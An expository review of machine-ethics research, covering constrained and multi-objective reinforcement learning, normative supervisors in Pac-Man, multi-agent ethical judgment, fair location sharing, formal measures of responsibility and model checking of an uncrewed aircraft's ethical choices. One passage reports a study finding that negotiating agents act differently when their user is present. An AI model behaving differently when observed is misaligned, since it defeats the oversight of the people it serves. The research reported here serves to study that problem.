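Without any norm, the average is 0 for both values. A norm against entering without knocking removes the second row, which raises the average for privacy to (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 and lowers the average for safety to (0.2 − 0.6)/2 = −0.2. The norm therefore promotes privacy and demotes safety, and the designer needs a priority or weights to decide whether to adopt it.

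The average also treats every possible step as equally likely. If the robot always knocked when the norm was in force, safety would score +0.2 instead of −0.2. A designer who knows what the agents are likely to do should weight each step by its probability.

Representing values as preferences and rewards is one of several things researchers mean by "value alignment". McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of the term were diverse and often shallow. Some definitions are about coordinating objective functions. The reviewers seemed to find one by Serramia and co-authors, which focuses on preferences between norms, far removed from the rest.

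### Ethics as a constraint on policies

A Markov decision process specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and what reward the agent receives. A policy determines what the agent does in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. In reinforcement learning, an agent looks for a good policy by trial and error.

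The reward normally represents the agent's task, such as arriving quickly. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) keeps this reward unchanged and adds a moral principle as a constraint. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the principle. The *price of morality* is the expected reward lost by satisfying the principle, measured as the largest difference, over all states, between the expected reward of the best policy overall and that of the best moral policy. If no policy satisfies the principle, the system is "unrealizable" and the developer has to reconsider it.

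Svegliato and colleagues offer simplified versions of three moral theories. Their "divine command theory" is a list of forbidden states, and a policy must have no chance of entering any of them. Their "prima facie duties" carry penalties for neglect, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance. Their "virtue ethics" allows an action in a state only if a moral exemplar has taken it there. All three are linear constraints on how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state, so standard linear programming can find the best policy that satisfies them.

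They tested a simulated car on three journeys through a city where each road has a 20 per cent chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. "High" speed is 10 miles per hour above the limit, "normal" is at the limit and "low" is 10 below it. Without a moral principle, the car takes the shortest route at high speed. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the value of that policy.

| What the principle requires | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
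|---|---|---|---|
| Never drive at high speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Nor at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Keep neglect of duties within 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Keep neglect of duties within 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Drive like cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Also avoid highways and crowded places, as other exemplars do | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

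The second and fifth rows are identical, although one comes from "divine command theory" and the other from "virtue ethics". The cautious exemplars drive at normal speed in light pedestrian traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic, which is also the fastest way to drive without entering the forbidden states. The speeds the designer rules out therefore matter more here than the names of the theories.

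The tolerance for neglected duties has an odd effect. With a limit of 9, the car sometimes drives at high speed on the first road of one journey only because it has tolerance left. W. D. Ross held that prima facie duties give way to weightier duties, but he did not think that people may neglect their duties up to a set limit to get to the office sooner.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make the car follow some moral requirements, once by changing the rewards and once by filling in the prima facie duties. Every policy made with the duties was optimal and met the requirements, while most of those made with the rewards were either unnecessarily slow or broke the requirements too often. The mean development time was 24 minutes with the duties and 45 with the rewards. The sample was small, and one requirement favoured the duties because it allowed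 certain violations "at most once in expectation", which is the kind of limit a tolerance expresses. Still, the result suggests that even experts find it hard to predict what a change in rewards will do.

### Ethics as a second reward

If a designer does put ethics into the rewards, the penalties must outweigh what the agent gains by violating norms. Suppose one policy earns 10 and violates a norm once, while another earns 7 and violates nothing. With a penalty of w for each violation, the first policy is worth 10 − w, so the agent prefers the second only if w is greater than 3. At exactly 3 the policies tie, and the agent might learn either.

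The required penalty is higher if violations are rare. If the first policy violates the norm only one time in ten, it is worth 10 − 0.1w, so w has to be greater than 30. In general, the penalty must exceed the extra reward from the unethical policy divided by the expected number of extra violations.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) turns this calculation into a general method. It gives the agent three reward functions: one for its own task, one that punishes norm violations, and one that rewards praiseworthy actions. A policy is *ethical* if no other policy does better on either of the last two rewards. It is *ethical-optimal* if it also earns the most task reward of any ethical policy.

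They prove that if an ethical policy exists, some finite weight on the two ethical rewards makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal. For any given unethical policy, a large enough weight makes it worse than an ethical one. A finite decision process has finitely many policies that choose a definite action in each state, so the designer can set a weight larger than those needed to rule out each unethical one.

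Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the method with the Public Civility Game. An agent finds garbage blocking the way to its goal. It can throw the garbage at another agent, which earns a punishment of −10, or push it into a bin, which earns a reward of 10. The agent receives 20 for being at its goal and −1 at every other step. The algorithm finds three policies that are optimal for some weight:

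| Policy | Task reward | Punishment | Praise | Optimal when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent, but do not use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.7 or more |

The same calculation gives the boundaries. The first two policies tie when 4.67 − 10w = 2.27, so w = 0.24. The last two tie when 2.27 = 0.59 + 2.4w, so w = 0.7. Any weight above 0.7 therefore works, and a learning agent in an environment designed this way learned to use the bin. This is a very small test, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave more complex environments to future work.

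The theorem assumes that one policy can be best at both avoiding violations and earning praise. Suppose the other agent blocked the only way to the bin, so that nobody could bin the garbage without hitting that agent. No policy would then meet the paper's definition of ethical, and the theorem would give no guarantee. It covers conflicts between ethics and self-interest, but not the conflicts between ethical demands that make moral dilemmas hard.

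*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends keeping the rewards separate for longer, with one component for each virtue or moral value. The designer can then look at all the policies that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy is better on one component without being worse on another. All three policies in the civility game are Pareto optimal, including the one that throws garbage at a neighbour. This makes the trade-offs visible, but someone still has to choose which policy to use.

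### Filtering a learner's actions

A designer can also let the agent learn a policy without restrictions and block any action that violates a norm. In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a "normative supervisor" to do this. It represents norms in defeasible deontic logic, whose rules can have exceptions. Before the agent acts, a theorem prover works out which actions comply with the norms in the current state, and the supervisor intervenes only if the agent's preferred action is not among them.

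The main test environment is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player earns extra points for eating frightened ghosts. A "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat any ghosts, and a "vegetarian" one must not eat the blue ghost. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) repeated the experiment with another logical encoding of the norms, training the agent on 250 games and testing the supervisor on 1,000. The designer can turn a vegan Pac-Man into a vegetarian one by changing a rule, without the retraining that penalties would require.

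A filter is weak because it looks only at the next action. Svegliato and colleagues criticise "ethical governors" in general for this. An agent that has learned to chase ghosts may enter a corridor where every available move means eating one, and the filter can no longer prevent it. In a 2022 journal article, Neufeld and colleagues set out to handle situations in which no compliant action exists, but it would be better to avoid them.

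*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) therefore uses the supervisor during training as well. When the theorem prover finds that the agent has violated a norm, the agent receives a punishment that it can learn from. The method was tested on a miniature Pac-Man game with a single ghost, because the learning method could not handle the full version. Pac-Man had a duty to be "benevolent", and further rules had to specify that eating the ghost was incompatible with this. The method reportedly works whatever the size of the punishment, which is plausible if the learner gives strict priority to avoiding violations.

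Few situations come with a list of norms that a theorem prover can use. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) replaces the prover with classifiers that predict whether an action has an ethically relevant attribute. The agents first learn to maximise their reward in 134 text-based games, and the classifiers then steer their choices during play. The designer can adjust the balance between reward and ethics without retraining. The paper reports that this method is effective against several kinds of ethical violation and power-seeking. But a classifier can miss a violation, and nobody can check its predictions line by line as they can check a proof.

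### Can a duty have a price?

Many people would object to any method that assigns a numerical penalty to a violation, because a robot that loses 3 points for stealing will steal whenever stealing gains it more than 3. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to buy something and should never decide to steal it.

Their theorem gives part of the answer. If the penalty is high enough, no gain in the environment is worth a violation, so the robot behaves as if stealing were absolutely forbidden. But a penalty that is high enough in one environment may be too low in another. If the task reward in the earlier calculation rose so that the unethical policy earned 20 instead of 10, the penalty would have to exceed 13, and a robot with a penalty of 4 would start to steal. A constraint avoids this problem because it does not depend on the task reward.

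The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions. Suppose a car can exceed the speed limit by any amount x between 0 and 1, earning a reward of x but hitting someone with probability x². If the penalty for hitting someone is w, the expected reward from speeding is x − wx². This is positive whenever x is less than 1/w, so driving slightly too fast increases the expected reward however large the penalty is.

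Absolute duties also cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Svegliato and colleagues' first principle forbids any action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state. If hitting a pedestrian is a forbidden state and every journey carries a one-in-a-billion chance of it, the principle forbids the car from driving at all. Most people accept some risk of killing someone each time they drive, although they would not kill someone deliberately for any sum of money. A strict constraint suits duties that an agent can be certain of fulfilling, such as not stealing. For duties to avoid risks, a designer seems to need some kind of trade-off.

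Strict priority between norms has the same problem. AIhub describes a 2025 method called "ordered normative restraining bolts", which treats each norm as a separate objective and ranks them. It was meant to replace penalties that designers had to tune by trial and error. Neufeld (2026) points out that an agent with strictly ordered norms may ignore all but the most important one. Suppose one policy violates the top norm 0.010 times per game and the second norm five times, while another violates the top norm 0.011 times and the second norm never. Strict priority selects the first policy, because the second norm matters only when policies tie on the top norm, and exact ties are rare when outcomes are uncertain. Neufeld uses a weaker form of priority instead and reports better overall performance in Pac-Man.

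Results from Pac-Man may not generalise to harder moral problems. Rosen, Singh, Gelo and co-authors have built MoralityGym, a benchmark of 98 trolley-style problems. It ranks norms by importance and scores an agent's morality separately from its success at the task. In the first tests, existing methods for safe reinforcement learning showed "key limitations".

### Learning values from behaviour

So far the designer has chosen the weights, but a program could instead try to infer them from people's choices. Suppose someone chooses a policy that earns 7 with no violations over one that earns 10 with one violation. If a weighted sum describes their values, their penalty for a violation is more than 3. If they then accept a violation to earn 12 instead of 7, the penalty is less than 5.

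Someone who never violates the norm is harder to interpret. Their penalty for violating it must be larger than any temptation they have faced, but their behaviour cannot show whether the penalty is merely large or whether they regard the norm as absolute. The difference matters when the program faces bigger temptations.

People also fail to live up to their own values. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) discuss a method by Wu and Lin that adds an ethical reward based on how closely the agent behaves like an average human. Chaput and colleagues point out that humans sometimes drive too fast or act out of spite, so somebody has to inspect the data before an agent learns from it. They also worry that social norms change. Their own algorithms can adapt when the reward function changes, and outperformed standard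 methods in a simulation of households sharing electricity.

One way to avoid learning people's bad habits is to ask for their judgments instead of watching what they do. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) studied when people think it is acceptable to cut in line. They modelled these judgments with a graph of preferences related to CP-nets, in which the setting can affect what people prefer. For example, someone may have one set of preferences at an airport and another elsewhere, and the model does not have to rank the two settings. The model predicted people's judgments better than standard machine learning methods.

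The study covered one fairly minor norm, though Awad and colleagues think the approach would generalise. An agent that used such a model could predict when people are likely to excuse someone for jumping the queue, but it would need some other reason to think they are right.

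## What changes when several agents act together?

Jumping a queue is wrong only because other people are waiting in it. Most of the methods described so far treat other people as part of the agent's environment. The agent has a list of plans and knows, or can estimate, what each would lead to. In a multi-agent system, which is a set of agents (artificial or human) whose actions affect one another, the result of a plan also depends on what the others decide to do.

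Suppose two robots see two people drowning, and each has time to save one. If both robots follow a rule to save the nearer swimmer, and the same swimmer is nearer to both, they save her together and the other swimmer drowns. A rule to choose the plan with the best outcome does not solve the problem by itself, because each robot's best plan is to save whichever swimmer the other robot leaves. If each expects the other to go to the nearer swimmer, both go to the farther one.

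These robots at least share a goal. If one were a salvage robot whose only goal was to save the swimmers' boat, the other would be wrong to leave half the rescue to it. As Chaput and colleagues point out, even a fully ethical agent would have to work with agents that may have different ethical preferences, or none. Such an agent therefore needs some way to judge the others.

### The Ethicaa judgment process

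Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a process, later called Ethicaa, that an agent can use both to choose its own actions and to judge those of others. It suits BDI agents, which designers program in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. It has four stages:

- *Awareness*: the agent forms beliefs about the situation and updates its desires.
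- *Evaluation*: it works out which actions would satisfy a desire and which it is able to carry out.
- *Goodness*: it applies moral rules to find the moral actions. A rule can concern an action ("killing a human is immoral") or a value ("being generous is good"). A separate list states which actions support which values, for example that giving to a poor agent supports generosity.
- *Rightness*: it tests each action against several ethical principles, then uses an order of preference among the principles to select the rightful action.

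Goodness and rightness are separate because an action can be bad and still be acceptable. Cointe and colleagues give the example of a starving orphan who steals an apple.

Their main example comes from Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant. A fugitive is hiding in a man's house, and a pursuer who wants to kill the fugitive asks the householder where he is, threatening to kill the householder if he does not cooperate. The householder's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and he wants to avoid trouble with the pursuer. He considers three principles, with these results:

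| Action | A moral rule or desire supports it | No moral rule forbids it | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | pass | fail | pass |
| Lie | pass | fail | fail |
| Refuse to answer | pass | pass | pass |

The householder ranks double effect first, then the principle about forbidden actions, then the one about support. Telling the truth and refusing tie on double effect, and refusing wins on the next principle. Refusing would win under any order because it passes all three tests. The entries in the table therefore matter more here than the ranking. Cointe and colleagues fill them in without deriving them from a model of the case, and no entry counts against refusing, even though refusing may get the householder killed.

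### Judging other agents

An agent judges another by running the same process and checking whether the other's action is among those the process selects. The verdict depends on whose beliefs and principles the process uses. Cointe and colleagues illustrate this with a program about Robin Hood, who believes that Paul is the only poor person around. Robin would like to court Marian and steal from the rich, but none of his options satisfies his highest principle and only giving to Paul satisfies the next one, so he ought to give to Paul.

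Robin then learns that Little John has given something to Peter. In a *blind* judgment, Robin uses only his own beliefs and principles. He thinks Peter is not poor, so he judges Little John unethical. In a *partially informed* judgment, he replaces some of his own information with Little John's. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, so Robin judges him ethical after taking these beliefs into account. Robin could instead borrow another agent's moral rules, much as a layperson can judge a doctor by the medical code of conduct. In a *fully informed* judgment, he replaces all his own beliefs, desires, rules and principles with the other agent's.

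The program's verdicts are rather harsh. Robin selects a single action, so in his blind judgment he counts anyone who does something else as unethical, even if they only wait. Cointe and colleagues want to add degrees to these judgments, so that an agent can measure how far a behaviour is from being right.

Judgments like these could help an agent decide whom to trust. In *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent uses the process to build an image of how ethically the others behave, which informs how it cooperates with them. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier also use the process in agents that trade financial assets according to their stakeholders' values.

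A fully informed judgment would be a poor basis for trust. If Prince John's principles require him to tax the poor, he passes the judgment whenever he taxes them, which makes him predictable but not trustworthy. Using the other agent's beliefs with one's own values seems better, because it excuses honest mistakes but not bad values. But then Little John has a reason to claim that he thought Peter was poor, and Cointe and colleagues leave aside how Robin would find out what Little John really believed. Watching an agent's behaviour may not be enough either. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) studies agents that negotiate for users, and reports that they behave differently depending on whether the user is present. It describes some of the behaviour as misaligned and potentially harmful in real use.

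### Norms and the people they affect

The two rescue robots do not need to work out each other's intentions if they share a norm, such as "the robot with the lower serial number takes the swimmer further north". The norm is arbitrary, but it works because both robots follow it and each can count on the other to do so.

A norm can coordinate agents well and still be unfair. If small delivery robots always give way to large ones, there are no collisions, but the small robots' customers always wait longer. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) warn in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* that self-interested agents may settle on norms that exploit some of them for the benefit of others. An agent that learns norms by copying its neighbours would learn these exploitative norms too.

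Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, argue that designers should assess the whole system of people, organisations and programs as well as each agent. They distinguish the *principals*, who make decisions in the system, from the wider group of *stakeholders*, who have an interest in how it works. When a hospital transfers a patient, the doctor and nurse are principals, but the patient is usually only a stakeholder. They also distinguish an individual's "ethical posture", such as caring about other people's preferences, from that of the system, which might aim for the greatest total welfare or for the smallest disparities. The two can differ, as when a considerate agent operates in a system designed to ignore disparities. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

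### Sharing a location fairly

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) applies these ideas to an app that shares its user's location. Frank, a student, has promised his mother, Grace, to tell her where he is when he is away from home. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who forbids him to share Harold's location publicly. The app can share their location with everyone, with common friends or only with Grace.

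An Elessar agent scores each option on each person's values and gives every value a weight. An option's *loss* on a value is its shortfall from the best available score, divided by the gap between the best and worst scores and multiplied by the value's weight. The table shows the values on which the options differ.

| Loss | Everyone | Common friends | Only Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's pleasure (weight 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
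| Frank's recognition (weight 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Frank's security (weight 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harold's privacy (weight 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total loss** | 4.5 | 6 | 5 |
| **Largest single loss** | 4 | 4 | 2 |

An agent that minimised the total loss would share the location with everyone. Elessar also uses the largest single loss. It rescales both measures so that the best option gets 0 and the worst gets 1, then averages them. Sharing only with Grace gets (5 − 4.5)/(6 − 4.5) = ⅓ on the total and 0 on the largest loss, which averages about 0.17. Sharing with everyone averages 0.5 and sharing with common friends averages 1, so the app shares the location only with Grace.

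Ajmeri and colleagues connect this method to the *maximin* principle of the philosopher John Rawls, which gives priority to making the worst-off as well off as possible. But Rawls compared people, and the largest loss in the table is on a single value. If we add up each person's losses, Frank loses 5 and Harold loses nothing when the app tells only Grace, while Frank loses 0.5 and Harold loses 4 when it tells everyone. The largest loss to any one person is therefore smaller if the app tells everyone. Most people would probably still side with Harold, but because he said no, not because of this arithmetic.

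In simulations, Elessar improved the experience of the worst-off person. Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students about their values and privacy preferences, and used the answers to create a society of 580 agents that moved between places such as an airport, a library and a bar. They compared Elessar with three simpler strategies. They measured fairness as 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period of time.

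| Strategy | Mean experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Follow the user's own preferences | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Follow the majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |
| Share as little as possible | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |

Sharing as little as possible did worst on all three measures, since people value pleasure, recognition and safety as well as privacy. In a society where most people were relaxed about privacy, following the majority gave a slightly higher mean than Elessar (1.387 against 1.383) but a lower worst experience (−0.921 against −0.667).

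Ajmeri and colleagues set the numerical utilities themselves, based on the survey, so the results show what the method can do when agents already know what people care about. They also acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones. For example, someone who claimed an enormous weight for their privacy could usually get the outcome they wanted.

### Agents that learn to share

Elessar agents start with norms given to them, but agents can also develop their own. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri simulated four agents that gather and eat berries and can throw them to one another. In one version, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments produce more than others. A norm here is a behaviour that at least 90 per cent of the agents have adopted, which in a group of four means all of them.

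Each agent learns by trial and error from rewards for finding food, eating and surviving. The researchers added a reward of 0.4 whenever an agent improved the well-being of the worst-off agent, and a penalty of 0.4 whenever it could have done so but didn't. They compare the reward to the happiness of helping and the penalty to guilt. In one norm that emerged, a healthy agent with a moderate supply of berries throws one when its neighbours are doing badly.

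The comparison group had no such reward or penalty, although its agents, too, earned something for throwing berries to others. Well-being measures how long an agent could survive given its health and the berries it is carrying. The Gini index measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1. The results for the allotments were:

| Measure | Comparison group | Maximin agents |
|---|---|---|
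| Inequality of well-being (Gini index) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest individual well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

Inequality halved, with no statistically significant difference in total berries eaten and a negligible effect on survival, so the gain came mainly from changes in who had food and when. The agents could see exactly how well everyone else was doing, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

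*Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) compared maximin with other principles in a similar world. One group of agents, the egoists, considered only their own rewards. Three other groups also received feedback on whether each action raised total welfare (utilitarian), helped the worst-off (maximin) or reduced inequality (egalitarian), with one principle per group. A fifth group received the average of the three kinds of feedback. If an action raised total welfare but increased inequality and did not affect the worst-off, the positive and negative feedback cancelled out.

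| Society | Inequality of berries (Gini index) | Fewest berries | Total berries | Steps survived, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.2 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| Combined | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

The utilitarian society did not have the highest total, and the maximin society did not have the highest minimum. This would be impossible if a single planner chose the best outcome for the whole society by each principle. Here, each agent learned separately, from signals about its own actions, while the others also changed their behaviour. Agents that all follow the same principle may therefore not produce the outcome that is best by that principle.

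The results are preliminary. Woodgate and Ajmeri report averages without significance tests, so the combined society's small advantage over the egalitarian one on inequality may be noise. They also gave every agent in a society the same principle and left mixed societies to future work. In a mixed society, an agent that shares its berries may do much worse if the others are egoists.

### Dividing responsibility

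If eleven committee members vote unanimously for a harmful policy, no single vote was needed, so none counts as a cause under the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead measure how far each member was from making a difference. A person's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the outcome depend on that person. Someone who is not a cause even after such changes has degree 0.

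In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before any given voter became decisive, at 6–5, so N = 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters is already decisive, so N = 0 and each has degree 1. In a 1001–0 vote, the degree is 1/501. The degrees add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote and 11/6 in the 11–0 vote, so they are not shares of a fixed total. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the measure agrees qualitatively with how people allocate responsibility.

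An agent's degree of responsibility also depends on which changes the model allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers voters who control blocks of votes. Suppose Ann casts eight votes and Bob casts three, all for the winner. Ann is decisive, so her degree of responsibility is 1. Bob would be decisive if Ann split her votes 4–4, so his is 1/2. But if the model doesn't allow voters to split their blocks, Ann's choice always settles the result and Bob has no responsibility.

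A person may also not know what their action will do. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the person believed (or perhaps should have believed) before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and kill him, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which. The one with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

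Neither measure considers intentions or what else the person could have done, and Chockler and Halpern do not offer them as a full account of moral responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add alternatives and their costs. To find how blameworthy someone is for an outcome, we compare the action they chose with each alternative:

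blameworthiness = (increase in the probability of the outcome) × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N

The increase counts as 0 if the chosen action did not make the outcome more likely, and the extra cost counts as 0 if the alternative was no more costly. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest result for any alternative. N is now a number larger than the cost of any action, and a larger N makes costs matter less.

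Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. If it pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with probability 0.2. If pulling the lever has no cost, an agent that does nothing has blameworthiness 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five. Suppose instead that Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life. His inaction raises the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but if the extra cost of saving him is 90 and N is 100, Bob's blameworthiness is 0.1. With N = 1,000 it would be 0.91. The formula does not determine N, so whoever chooses it decides how large a sacrifice an agent can be blamed for not making.

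### When nobody is responsible

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes three factories that together kill fish. Suppose that waste from any two factories is enough to kill the fish, and that all three release waste at once. No single factory could have saved the fish by holding back. The paper uses the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise, and by this principle none of the factories is individually responsible. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees called such cases "responsibility voids" in 2011. Computer scientists also call them responsibility gaps, as in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025).

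The responsibility gap sometimes closes if the factories decide in turn and can see what the others have done. If A releases waste and B does not, C determines whether the fish live, so C is responsible if it kills them. But if A and B both release waste, the fish die whatever C does. B could not have guaranteed their survival, because C might have released waste instead, and A could not have guaranteed it either, so the gap remains. Still, *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* concludes that simultaneous decisions are probably the worst option for holding individuals responsible.

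The opposite problem is having too many responsible agents. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) illustrates this with the US Constitution. If the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both could have made the bill law, so both are responsible for its failure. Giving one agent the decision removes both problems, but makes that agent a dictator. Another solution is for agent A to choose whether agent B or agent C decides. Only the agent who then decides is responsible, because A could not guarantee the result. There is also no dictator, because no agent can settle the matter from the start. But if A knew that B would choose the harmful option, most people would surely blame A as well.

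This suggests that the principle behind these results is too narrow. Harry Frankfurt argued against it in 1969, using cases in which a man willingly does something that someone else would have forced him to do if he had hesitated. The man seems responsible even though he could not have avoided it, and so do the factories. Chockler and Halpern's measure also gives each factory a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because its choice would have been decisive if one of the others had held back.

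Blameworthiness gives a stranger answer, since a factory is hardly to blame for releasing waste if it is almost certain that both of the others will too. Its waste makes a difference only if exactly one of the others releases waste. If it thinks that each will do so with probability 0.9, independently of the other, the probability that exactly one does is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which is also the factory's blameworthiness if holding back costs nothing extra. If the probability for each is 0.99, its blameworthiness falls to about 0.02. With such expectations, programs that controlled the factories by minimising their own blameworthiness would have almost no reason to hold back, and the fish would die. A norm against releasing waste would protect the fish if at least two factories followed it, whatever each expected of the others.

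## How can an agent's ethical behaviour be verified?

A norm against releasing waste protects the fish only if the programs that run the factories follow it. Engineers can test a program on examples, but it may pass every test and still violate the norm in a case nobody tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement in every case allowed by a model of the program.

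### Model checking

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their collaborators verify ethical agents by model checking. A model checker is a program that works out every state a system can reach and tests whether a property holds in every possible sequence of states. Engineers write the property in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □p means that p is true now and always will be, and ◇p means that p is true now or will be at some point.

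*Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) gives the example of a robot with two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is one. The robot must always try to stop when it believes there is an obstacle, which is written □(B obstacle → ◇stop), where B means "the agent believes". The checker replaces the sensors with every report they could give, which here means four combinations of beliefs. Believing there is both an obstacle and a path is the most likely to cause trouble, because both rules then apply. If the program used the first applicable rule in its list, and the path rule came first, the robot might never stop. The checker would find this case even if no tester had thought of it.

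For BDI agents, the group uses a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that AJPF checks the agent's actual program code before the agent runs, so the check does not slow it down.

### An aircraft that has to break a rule

Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft in a 2016 journal article and an earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. In normal flight, the aircraft's BDI agent uses plans that follow the Rules of the Air. If it has no suitable plan, or the plans it has tried are not working, it requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it risks violating. The designers ranked these concerns by seriousness for each phase of flight, and the agent uses the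 ranking to choose the plan that risks the least serious violations.

Ethical concerns are ranked by number, with higher numbers for more serious concerns. To compare two plans, the agent looks at the most serious concern that each one violates. If these are equally serious, it moves down the ranks until one plan violates fewer concerns than the other. In one scenario, an aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land.

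| Landing site | Concerns violated |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The field with people is the worst option because it violates a concern of rank 5. The other two options tie at rank 4, but only the field with power lines violates a concern of rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road. The agent considers only whether a plan risks violating a concern, and ignores how severe or likely the violation is. A field with one person at the far edge therefore counts the same as a crowded one.

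The group ran its first formal checks on a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head on. The rules say to turn right, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

- *Turn left*, which breaks the rule about turning right (φ₁, rank 2).
- *Return to base*, which risks hitting an aircraft (φ₄, rank 4).
- *Make an emergency landing*, which risks breaking a rule about flying below 500 feet (φ₂, rank 2), hitting objects on the ground (φ₃, rank 3) and hitting an aircraft (φ₄).

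The model let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment, so the checker explored every order in which the agent might try these plans. It tested one property for each concern. The property for φ₃ was:

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

In words, whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan violates φ₃, it believes that every other plan it has not yet tried violates φ₃ or φ₄. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds. Dennis and colleagues left open how well the method would scale to larger problems.

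*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) summarises the 2016 result as showing that the agent selects a plan that violates a principle only if all other available options are worse. The four properties in the earlier paper do not quite establish this. If turning left has failed and the agent makes an emergency landing instead of returning to base, all four properties still hold because both plans violate φ₄, but the ranking favours returning to base. The earlier paper says that further properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always makes the best choice.

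Dennis describes two other checks of the aircraft. In one, the checker tried every combination of concerns that the plans might violate and confirmed that the agent always chose the least unethical plan. This result would rule out the mistaken emergency landing. In the other, the plans and their effects were fixed but which plans were available varied, and the aircraft landed on a road only when no field was available.

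### What the proof does not cover

These proofs show that the program's choices conform to a ranking, given the program's beliefs, but not that the ranking is right. In another aircraft scenario, the brakes fail on the runway. The aircraft can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards an airport worker, or carry straight on towards a manned aircraft. According to the text of the earlier paper, hitting the manned aircraft is the most serious violation, and the agent turns left. But the paper's program listing numbers the same concerns in the opposite order, presumably by mistake. A program that used those numbers would carry straight on and still pass a check that it obeyed its own policy.

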